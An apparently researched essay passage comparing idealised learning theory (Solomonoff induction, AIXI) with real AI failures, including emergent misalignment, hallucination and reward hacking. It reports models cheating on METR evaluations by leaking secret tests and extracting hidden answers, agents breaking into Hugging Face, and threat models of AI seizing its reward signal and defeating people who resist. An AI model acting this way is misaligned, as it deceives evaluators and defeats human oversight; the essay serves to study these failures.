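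The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant as well as on what the code contained. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some models.

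The training examples fit at least two descriptions of the assistant. It could be malicious in general, or it could be helpful except that it writes insecure code. Both descriptions predict the insecure code equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. The human text used to train a model contains many malicious characters, but few who are kind and honest about everything except software security, so the general description may take fewer extra bits to specify.

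Work by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues in 2025 supports this. To train a model to give bad advice on only one subject, they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became harmful in general again. The general solution also reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a parameter change of the same size. This is good evidence that the training method favours the general solution, although the size of a parameter change is only a rough stand-in for program length.

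Still, the explanation came after the result. Someone could have used a simplicity prior to predict the result only if they had already guessed that "malicious" was the simpler description for this particular model.

The theory of near-ideal predictors also does not rule out such changes. Li and Teng analyse fine-tuning that mixes new examples with some of the original training data. If a tenth of the mix is original data and the predictor is within a thousandth of a bit of the ideal for the mix, its average total error on the original distribution is at most about 2.6 above the original mixture's. This limit grows to infinity as the share of original data falls to zero. It also applies only to the average error, so rare prompts could still bring out bad behaviour.

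### Photographs from new sources

The shifts that matter most in practice are often less dramatic, such as photographs from a new source or drawings of familiar objects. The biggest improvement on these came from broader training data. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP scored 88.9%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%.

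CLIP's results may reflect its training data, which probably included many drawings and cartoons, rather than a better ability to handle unfamiliar images. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training similar models on natural photographs only. Those models did much worse on renditions such as drawings and cartoons, which suggests that much of CLIP's advantage came from having seen similar images.

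More recent models have trained on still larger collections, so a test that was once out of distribution may no longer be. The extra data makes the models more useful, but it also makes it harder to measure how they would handle something unlike their training data. Good results on past shifts are evidence of robustness to the next kind only if we assume that it will resemble the earlier ones in some way. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if every possible series of learning problems is equally likely, then solving any number of them gives no information about the next.

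### Where the ideal's guarantee stops

An ideal learner would avoid the failures that its data contain enough evidence to prevent. It would probably find a compact law of motion from 20 billion symbols describing orbits, and it would learn to look for the coin if the coin were placed randomly in 2% of the levels.

No theorem establishes what the ideal learner would do in most of the other failure cases. The error bound covers only data from the process that the learner has been observing, and Li and Teng's distribution-shift theorem covers only environments that already had some weight in training. If border pixels are always black in training, the coin is always on the right, or every fine-tuning example is about code, the ideal learner's answer in other conditions depends on its prior.

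High confidence far from the data isn't always a mistake. A classifier that has learned to tell ice from steam by temperature should be more confident at 1,000 degrees than at 110. An ideal learner would also be confident at 1,000 degrees if all its simple hypotheses agreed, but it would be wrong if the true rule changed at 500.

The ideal learner has an advantage after a shift because it keeps learning. Suppose the data switch from one 100-bit process to another at an arbitrary step in the first billion. A program for the whole sequence needs about 240 bits, 100 for each process and about 40 for the time of the switch, so the learner's total error is at most about 166. A network with fixed parameters can adapt only through its input, and may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. But the ideal learner's bound holds only if the learner continues to receive the right answers.

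## Hallucination in language models

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Even questions that aren't designed to mislead the model can cause one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an AI researcher. They told it to answer only if it knew, but in three attempts in May 2025 it gave three different wrong dates. In 2023 lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had invented.

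Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a huge collection of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards hallucination, and post-training often fails to remove it.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a well-calibrated base model must state certain kinds of falsehood at a predictable rate. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes unusually good training data, in which every document is true, states at most one such fact, and is an independent draw from a source that never changes.

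Suppose the training data are a million posts about lunches, and half a million of them each state a fact that no other post states. If we remove one post at random, the probability that its fact appears in none of the remaining posts is 1/2. So about half of future posts should state facts that are missing from the training data. This is an example of the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and puts the probability that the next item is new at roughly the share of items seen exactly once.

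The proof then uses calibration. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. If it gives each of a thousand statements a probability of one in a million, those statements should together make up a thousandth of real text. About half of real posts are lunch statements the model has never seen, so a calibrated model must give about half of its probability to such statements.

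But almost all unseen lunch statements are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the few true ones. The model can't concentrate its probability on the true ones, so nearly half of the posts it generates will be false. With probability at least 99%, the hallucination rate $h$ satisfies

$$h\;\ge\;m-c-300\,\frac{T}{F}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $m$ is the share of training facts that appear once, $c$ measures miscalibration, $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false statements of this kind, and $n$ is the number of documents. If the false statements outnumber the true ones by a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model trained on the million posts hallucinates at least 49% of the time.

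Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that invents a random unseen statement with probability $m$ and otherwise repeats a random fact from the training data. The program is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is at most $m$, so no general theorem could show that calibrated models must hallucinate at a rate much higher than $m$.

The theorem gives no reason to expect false statements about national capitals, which appear in the data many times, or about arithmetic, which follows rules. It also gives no reason to expect invented academic references, because real ones appear in indexes, on personal web pages and in other papers. Base models did invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity was the cause. Even a model with many parameters has limited capacity for references, because it also needs those parameters for everything else it learns.

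The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It fails for someone who eats at the same café every day, and a model that learns the habit should hallucinate less about that person. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version of their result with weaker assumptions, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version gives no information once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of false candidates for each true statement. For birthdays, that limit would be about 364 documents.

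Even the formula above is weak for birthdays, because it subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, from $m$. It also covers only text that a model generates without a prompt, whereas most people use models by asking questions.

### Generating and judging statements

Kalai and Vempala addressed both problems with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in the 2025 paper, which relates generating true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and come from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from a list of $E$ possible errors. We can use a language model to take this test by marking a statement as valid if the model's probability for it is above $1/E$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

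$$\text{generation error}\;\ge\;2\times\text{test error}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta .$$

Here $V$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes the model can make on the test. If the model marks a false statement as valid, it generates that statement with probability above $1/E$. The test presents it with probability only $1/(2E)$, so this mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the test error.

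The model may also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gives 10% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. At most $V$ of these are true, each with a probability of at most $1/E$, so the true ones have a total probability of at most $V/E$, and the rest of the 10% goes to errors.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions the birthdays of 100 people, and the model spreads its probability evenly over all 36,500 possible statements about them. Each statement's probability is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects everything and gets half the test wrong. The bound then gives a generation error of at least 99.7%. The actual error is 364/365, also 99.7%.

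$\delta$ can be expected to be small after pretraining because, if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling them all by one factor would reduce the loss, and gradient descent should find such a simple improvement. The theorem isn't useful for a model that only repeats its training text. That model never errs if the text is true, but its $\delta$ is large because it gives no probability to the new facts in future text.

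Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error rate for questions about arbitrary facts, where "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. If there are a billion training examples and 20% of them are birthdays mentioned only once, a calibrated model gives false answers to at least 19% of questions. The bound assumes that questions have the same distribution in use as in training. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but expect more errors when the distributions differ.

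Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text may not solve the problem, since this theorem applies even when the text already contains many of them. Such examples show which facts the writers didn't know, which has little to do with which facts are missing from the model's training data.

The connection to judging also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

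None of this makes hallucination inevitable for a finished assistant. A program with a fixed database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions they cover and replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor model of human text.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little.

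If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, which beats declining. Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. An answer with a probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

$$q-L(1-q),$$

which is above zero only if $q$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.

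| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. It should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers.

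Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer.

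| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check reduced GPT-5's share of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its share of right answers by 7. Most users would probably welcome this change, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

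Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess on exams and decline elsewhere. When they did this, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. The check improved scores at every penalty, although at zero the researchers used a different version that chose the better of the two answers.

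The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful remedy. It doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination comes from this incentive. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that declines appropriately only when the prompt states the penalty would still cause problems in ordinary use.

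### Signals of knowing

A model that declines to answer at the right times needs some internal indication of what it can recall. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one using sparse autoencoders, the method that Gorton and Lewis applied to image classifiers. Certain directions in a model's internal activity responded to whether it recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

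Changing the activity along these directions changed whether the chat model refused to answer. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, so the signal probably existed before post-training, which then put it to use. The directions also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about an entity to the place where the model forms its answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how such a signal can misfire. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features for familiar entities suppressed them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Their explanation is that the familiar name switched off the default refusal, although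 the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

The signal in this case indicated that the name was familiar, but a correct answer required a particular fact about the person. Familiarity and knowledge usually occur together, which makes familiarity a shortcut for knowledge. The evidence for this account comes from a few prompts and one model, so it may explain only some hallucinations.

### How often current models answer wrongly

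*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A score of 100 means that every answer is right, and 0 means that right and wrong answers are equally common. The original version, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The best model at the time scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

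Scores have risen a lot since 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Its published figures can be used to work out how three models responded. GPT-5.5's results come from Artificial Analysis' earlier version of the test.

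| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the current version, but when it lacks the right answer it usually gives a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but gives far fewer wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

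The hallucination rate can mislead if read alone. Fable's rate is 69%, but about three-quarters of the answers it gives are right. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only about a billion parameters.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, at 4%, which is good evidence that a frontier model can learn to decline to answer. The questions are hard, so the figures don't measure how often the models make things up in ordinary conversation.

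### Likely text and true text

Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for any learning algorithm, including an idealised learner with unlimited computation. If the training text contains no information about someone's birthday, a perfect Bayesian predictor gives each of the 365 dates about the same probability. A date sampled from that predictor will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

Predicting a date after "She was born on" is correct, because the writer of a real document that begins this way nearly always knew the date and gave it. A predictor that answered "I don't know" would have a large log loss on such documents. The falsehood appears when someone treats a sample of likely text as a claim.

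The error bound for Solomonoff induction allows for this kind of ignorance. The ideal learner must see each arbitrary birthday before it can predict it. A random date takes $\log_2 365$ bits to specify, so each birthday adds about 8.5 bits to the shortest program for the data and about 5.9 to the limit on total error. A million birthdays add almost six million to that limit.

The ideal learner has an accurate record of its own uncertainty. Its highest probability for any date is 1/365, and a simple program could read that number and decline to answer. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the program would answer only when the probability exceeded 75%. On this kind of question, the ideal learner would avoid hallucination if people used its probabilities to decide whether to answer, but not if they sampled its output.

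This doesn't work for every question, because the probabilities are about text. If people can word a true answer in a hundred ways, each wording may have a low probability. If nine in ten documents repeat a popular myth, the ideal predictor will confidently give that false answer nine times in ten, even though it is well calibrated about what people write.

### Treating guesses as evidence

Generating text creates another problem, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). A sequence predictor treats everything in its context as evidence, including the text it has just written.

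Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and every training document comes from someone who knows which one and names it correctly. A predictor that doesn't know gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it writes "left" half the time. It then updates on that word:

$$P(\text{prize on left}\mid\text{“left”})=\frac{\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0}=1 .$$

The predictor now assigns probability 1 to something it guessed. The calculation would be right if a knowledgeable person had written "left", but the word came from the predictor and contains no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues argue that a system should treat its own outputs as interventions, in the sense used in the study of cause and effect. It should update on what happens after it writes "left", but not on having written it. The probability then stays at 1/2 until someone opens a box.

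The same mechanism can turn one false detail into several. After generating a false birthday, a predictor may add a matching star sign and age at graduation, because a writer who stated the date would have known it. Kalai and colleagues mention such snowballing errors among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have identified.

Exact Bayesian updating does not prevent this error, since the predictor in the example applied Bayes' rule perfectly. It would even pass the martingale test that Falck and colleagues applied to language models. Half of its runs end in certainty about the left box and half in certainty about the right, so the average probability it gives each box stays at 1/2. The mistake is the assumption that the new text comes from the same process as the training text.

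The remedy is different training data or a different training signal. Ortega and colleagues show that a system can learn to treat its outputs as interventions if training corrects them to what would have been right given its observations. Post-training on a model's own answers may provide some of this correction. An ideal learner would also learn that its own guesses are poor evidence if it had seen many of them, labelled as guesses and followed by the truth.

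### Errors the ideal would not make

An idealised learner would not make DeepSeek-V3's mistake about the letters in a word. It can run every short program, including one that splits tokens into letters and counts them, and its training text contains plenty of evidence for that program. It would avoid mistakes in arithmetic and other computable mathematics for the same reason. It would also remember every article title it had seen, so lack of capacity would not cause it to invent references.

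A learner with unlimited computation could answer questions that are too hard for any practical computer. Kalai and colleagues use decryption as an example of a question on which a real model must err or decline to answer, but this learner could try every key.

An ideal predictor trained on human text would still reproduce human errors. If people got a certain kind of sum wrong 1% of the time, the predictor's samples would contain the wrong answer about 1% of the time, even though it had learned the rule for the correct one. To get correct sums every time, someone would have to train it on verified answers or ask for the output of the rule.

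For prompts unlike anything in the training text, no theorem determines what the ideal learner would write, and its response depends on its prior. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", who don't exist. A learner might treat this as the start of a story and supply fifteen names, or as a mistake and point it out.

Learning when to decline raises the same issue. Suppose the training dialogues show an assistant declining to give birthdays it has never seen, but never cover chemical compounds. A rule of declining whenever the evidence is missing and a rule of doing so only for birthdays fit these dialogues equally well. The general rule is probably shorter, so a learner with a simplicity prior would probably also decline to invent a compound's melting point.

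## Failures that idealised agent theory did predict

Solomonoff induction only makes predictions, but researchers have also asked how an ideal learner would behave if it could act and was rewarded for doing well. Since at least 2005, some have argued that such a learner would take control of its reward instead of doing its task. AI systems now cheat on tests in ways that look similar, which raises the question of whether the theory predicted this behaviour or only fits it in hindsight.

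### An ideal learner that can act

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter presented in a 2005 book, combines Solomonoff induction with planning. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation $o$, which includes a reward $r(o)$ between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce observations, and shorter programs again get more weight. After a history $h$, the agent calculates the value of each possible action $a$:

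$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\xi(o\mid h,a)\Bigl[r(o)+\max_{a'}V(hao,a')\Bigr].$$

The agent calculates the value of each action as an average over the observations that might follow. For each observation, it adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, repeating the calculation up to a fixed number of steps ahead. It then takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.6, and lever B is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. With one step left, the agent pulls A, because B gives only 0.5 on average. With ten steps left, it tries B first. Half the time it earns 10 in total, and half the time it switches to A and earns 5.4. The average is 7.7, compared with 6 for using A throughout, so the agent explores without being programmed to be curious.

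*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI, like Solomonoff induction, is modelled as separate from its environment. A real robot's camera and the computer that records its reward are physical objects in its environment that the robot might be able to alter.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) represents this possibility with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it, for example to replace every reward with 1.

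Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step on average. Not using it earns $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box if

$$P>P\,\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{or}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent must be more than 91% sure. The agent might use the box at lower confidence, because these thresholds assume that honest work earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The formula for $V$ counts earned and forged rewards in the same way.

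Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AIXI in 2005. By 2020, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* treated AIXI's eventual "reward hijacking" as a known defect and proposed a modified agent to avoid it.

Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to learn about the box. They also consider agents with other objectives. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would use the box to fake observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because forged inputs would stop it from learning about the more complicated world outside.

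The agent also has a reason to protect itself if the environment can change its code. Ring and Orseau describe a special case in which the agent either keeps its code or becomes a simple program that sets the reward to 0. The best strategy for maximising reward is then the same as the best strategy for survival. The agent needs to forge only the reward, so it can still watch the rest of the world for threats.

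These results depend heavily on the objective. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard recommends defining an agent's objective in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent whose objective is a clean floor in its world model gains nothing by tampering with its camera. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with an inaccurate one would have simpler and more serious problems. The theory therefore predicts tampering by agents that maximise an input signal, but not necessarily by every highly intelligent agent.

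### Reward as a message about the goal

An agent might instead treat its reward as information about what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can never observe what people want separately from the reward.

Suppose operators send an agent a reward of 1 whenever a factory runs well. The agent's goal could be a well-run factory or a signal that reads 1, and both hypotheses fit all its data. The agent can test them by setting the signal to 1 while the factory is running badly. It then receives a reward of 1, which only the signal hypothesis predicted. The operators never wanted this, but the agent's evidence about its goal comes through the signal, so no observation can refute the hypothesis that the signal itself was the goal.

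The test can be worthwhile even if the signal hypothesis seems unlikely. Suppose the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of 1%, honest work earns 0.8 units of reward per step, and the test loses one unit if the hypothesis is false. Over 1,000 steps, controlling the signal would earn an extra 200 units, so the test has an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 0.99. Over 50 steps, the expected gain is only 0.1, and the agent wouldn't run the test. Cohen and colleagues therefore discuss short planning horizons as a possible remedy, among others such as imitating people, though they have concerns about each.

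Their argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and it must rationally weigh what it would gain and lose by testing them. It must not start with a strong bias against the signal hypothesis, and it must lose little by running the test. The agent must also be able to take control of the signal, which Cohen and colleagues consider likely if it has a wide range of actions and no theoretical argument rules it out. It must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. It would then keep using resources to make its control of the reward more secure. The University of Oxford's article about the paper, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes a contest for energy that leaves people without enough to grow food.

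Whether the assumption about bias holds depends on the prior. If an agent has only ever seen chess boards, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess needs a much shorter program than one that describes Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that stores the reward. An ideal agent might then give the signal hypothesis almost no weight. Cohen expects this bias to be weaker in agents that do useful work in the real world, since they need a detailed model of it anyway. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate the relevant prior weights.

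### What reward does to a network

In 2022 Alex Turner challenged the application of these arguments to neural networks in *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI calculates which actions will bring the most reward. In a basic form of reinforcement learning for networks, reward instead determines how the parameters change:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

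Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward that followed. A large reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The training program needs $R$, but the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it.

Turner therefore expects that trained networks will not mainly value reward for its own sake. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may become good at finding rubbish and inclined to put it away, without valuing the number that the training program recorded. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin also learned a goal that differed from its reward. Another difference is that AIXI could tamper as soon as it worked out how, whereas this kind of training reinforces only behaviour that the network has already tried.

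Cohen argues that some tasks require an agent to seek reward deliberately. Suppose an agent trains on a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what the score depends on and then pursue that. Training on many such tasks favours this strategy, and the agent may use it elsewhere.

This is a good reason to think that training can produce agents that seek high scores. It doesn't establish that such an agent would take over the computer that stores the score. People often try hard to win a game without wanting to alter the scoreboard.

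### Cheating on evaluations

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model revealed information about secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

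The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

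METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

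In 2011 and 2022, well before these incidents, idealised agent theory predicted that a capable agent might exploit the mechanism that measures success. The prediction applied only to agents that maximise reward, and it didn't specify which trained systems would behave like this, when they would start or how often they would do it. Explaining GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as the behaviour of an approximate AIXI means fitting the theory to the behaviour after the fact.

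It isn't a very close fit, either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes interfering with the process that produces reward from exploiting a badly designed reward function. METR's two examples from June are closer to exploiting a weak test, because the model obtained hidden information without changing how METR calculated the score. Ring and Orseau also mention this simpler problem, noting that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will learn to turn in circles.

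A model that cared only about its actual reward would also have little reason to cheat in an evaluation after training, when its score no longer changes its parameters. It might still cheat if it believed it was in training. METR observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, so this is possible, but a habit learned in training is a simpler explanation for the cheating.

Such a habit can develop without the model planning about reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 99% of attempts and tries an exploit in the other 1%. The honest method succeeds 30% of the time and the exploit 90%. If each round of training multiplies each method's share of attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to sum to one, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts triples every round. After five rounds, the model uses the exploit 71% of the time. Real training is more complicated,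 but the example needs only a flawed reward and an exploit that the model occasionally tries.

The general idea is also older than AIXI. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever that stimulated certain areas of their brains. Economists have a related principle, traced to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Anyone who knew of either could have expected trained systems to exploit their scores.

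The idealised theory would have stronger support if a system took control of its actual reward by a method that training had never reinforced, and gave up progress on its task to do so. AIXI would do this if it expected the tampering to increase its reward, whereas the simpler account gives little reason to expect it. The cheating that METR described in June doesn't meet this standard.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

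In a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of Solomonoff induction's hypotheses could manipulate its predictions. This claim about the ideal learner remains untested.

Some short programs simulate a universe from simple laws and output the symbols found at a particular place in it. Intelligent beings could evolve in such a universe. They might realise that a learner elsewhere could be using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and that a program simulating their universe would be one of the learner's hypotheses. They could then control that program's predictions by writing symbols at the place it reads. If they predicted the learner's data correctly for years, their program would keep its weight while less accurate ones lost theirs. They could then make a false prediction just when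 it would lead the learner to a decision that benefited them.

This only works if the manipulators' program has enough prior weight compared with an honest one. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose the honest program needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to specify which camera the learner's data come from. The manipulators' universe also needs 300 bits, but they write at a place that takes only 50 bits to specify. They don't know which learner they are influencing, so they have to divide their efforts among many possible targets. With $2^{120}$ equally attractive targets, this adds 120 bits. Their total is then 470 bits against the honest program's 500, which gives their program about a billion times the weight of the honest one. With $2^{180}$ targets, their total is 530 bits, and the honest program has about a billion times the weight of theirs.

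The error bound limits how much harm the manipulators can do. If the honest program is 500 bits long, the learner's total expected squared error is at most about 347. Each confident false prediction also greatly reduces the weight of the program that made it. But the bound doesn't rule out one confident error at a critical moment, just as it didn't in the example of the billion zeros.

The main objection is that the argument depends on unlimited computation. To make predictions, the learner has to simulate entire universes, including the intelligent beings in them. No physical system could do this for every short program, so the manipulators would have no exact Solomonoff learner to influence. Ebtekar and colleagues cite evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but it concerns a bias towards simplicity and learning from context, and doesn't establish that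 networks simulate civilisations. Their version of the theory could also weaken the argument, because it measures program length relative to what the learner already has. If the learner already has a description of its camera and surroundings, the honest program may need only a few bits to specify them, which would remove much of the manipulators' advantage.

A weaker form of the worry could apply to practical systems. A search through many programs might find one containing an agent that has its own aims and predicts accurately only while doing so serves them. An argument about the weights Solomonoff's prior assigns to programs can't settle whether gradient descent would find such a program, because that depends on training.

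## Do these failures show that idealised frameworks mislead?

Idealised agent theory predicted that a capable agent might exploit the way people measure its success. But nobody seems to have used Solomonoff induction to predict adversarial images, or the rings that defeat KataGo, before researchers found them. Some critics conclude that reasoning about ideal learners gives a misleading picture of how advanced AI systems will go wrong. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

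1. Idealised learners don't make the mistakes that trained networks make.
2. Networks keep making these mistakes as they become more capable.
3. Therefore, people who reason from idealised learners will expect the wrong dangers.

### How well the premises hold up

An ideal learner would avoid some of these mistakes but make others. It would count the letters in a word correctly, and if it knew the rules of Go, it would never lose a won game to a cyclic attack. But an ideal learner would use hospital marks to diagnose pneumonia, and it would invent birthdays if someone sampled its predictions. In many other cases, no theorem determines what it would do.

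The evidence that the mistakes persist is also mixed, and it is strongest for failures that an opponent searches for. Cyclic attacks beat Go programs that play far better than any person, and scaling up one kind of image classifier looked like an impractical way to make it robust. But broader training data greatly improved the recognition of drawings, and Gemini 4 Argon usually declines to answer hard factual questions that it would otherwise get wrong.

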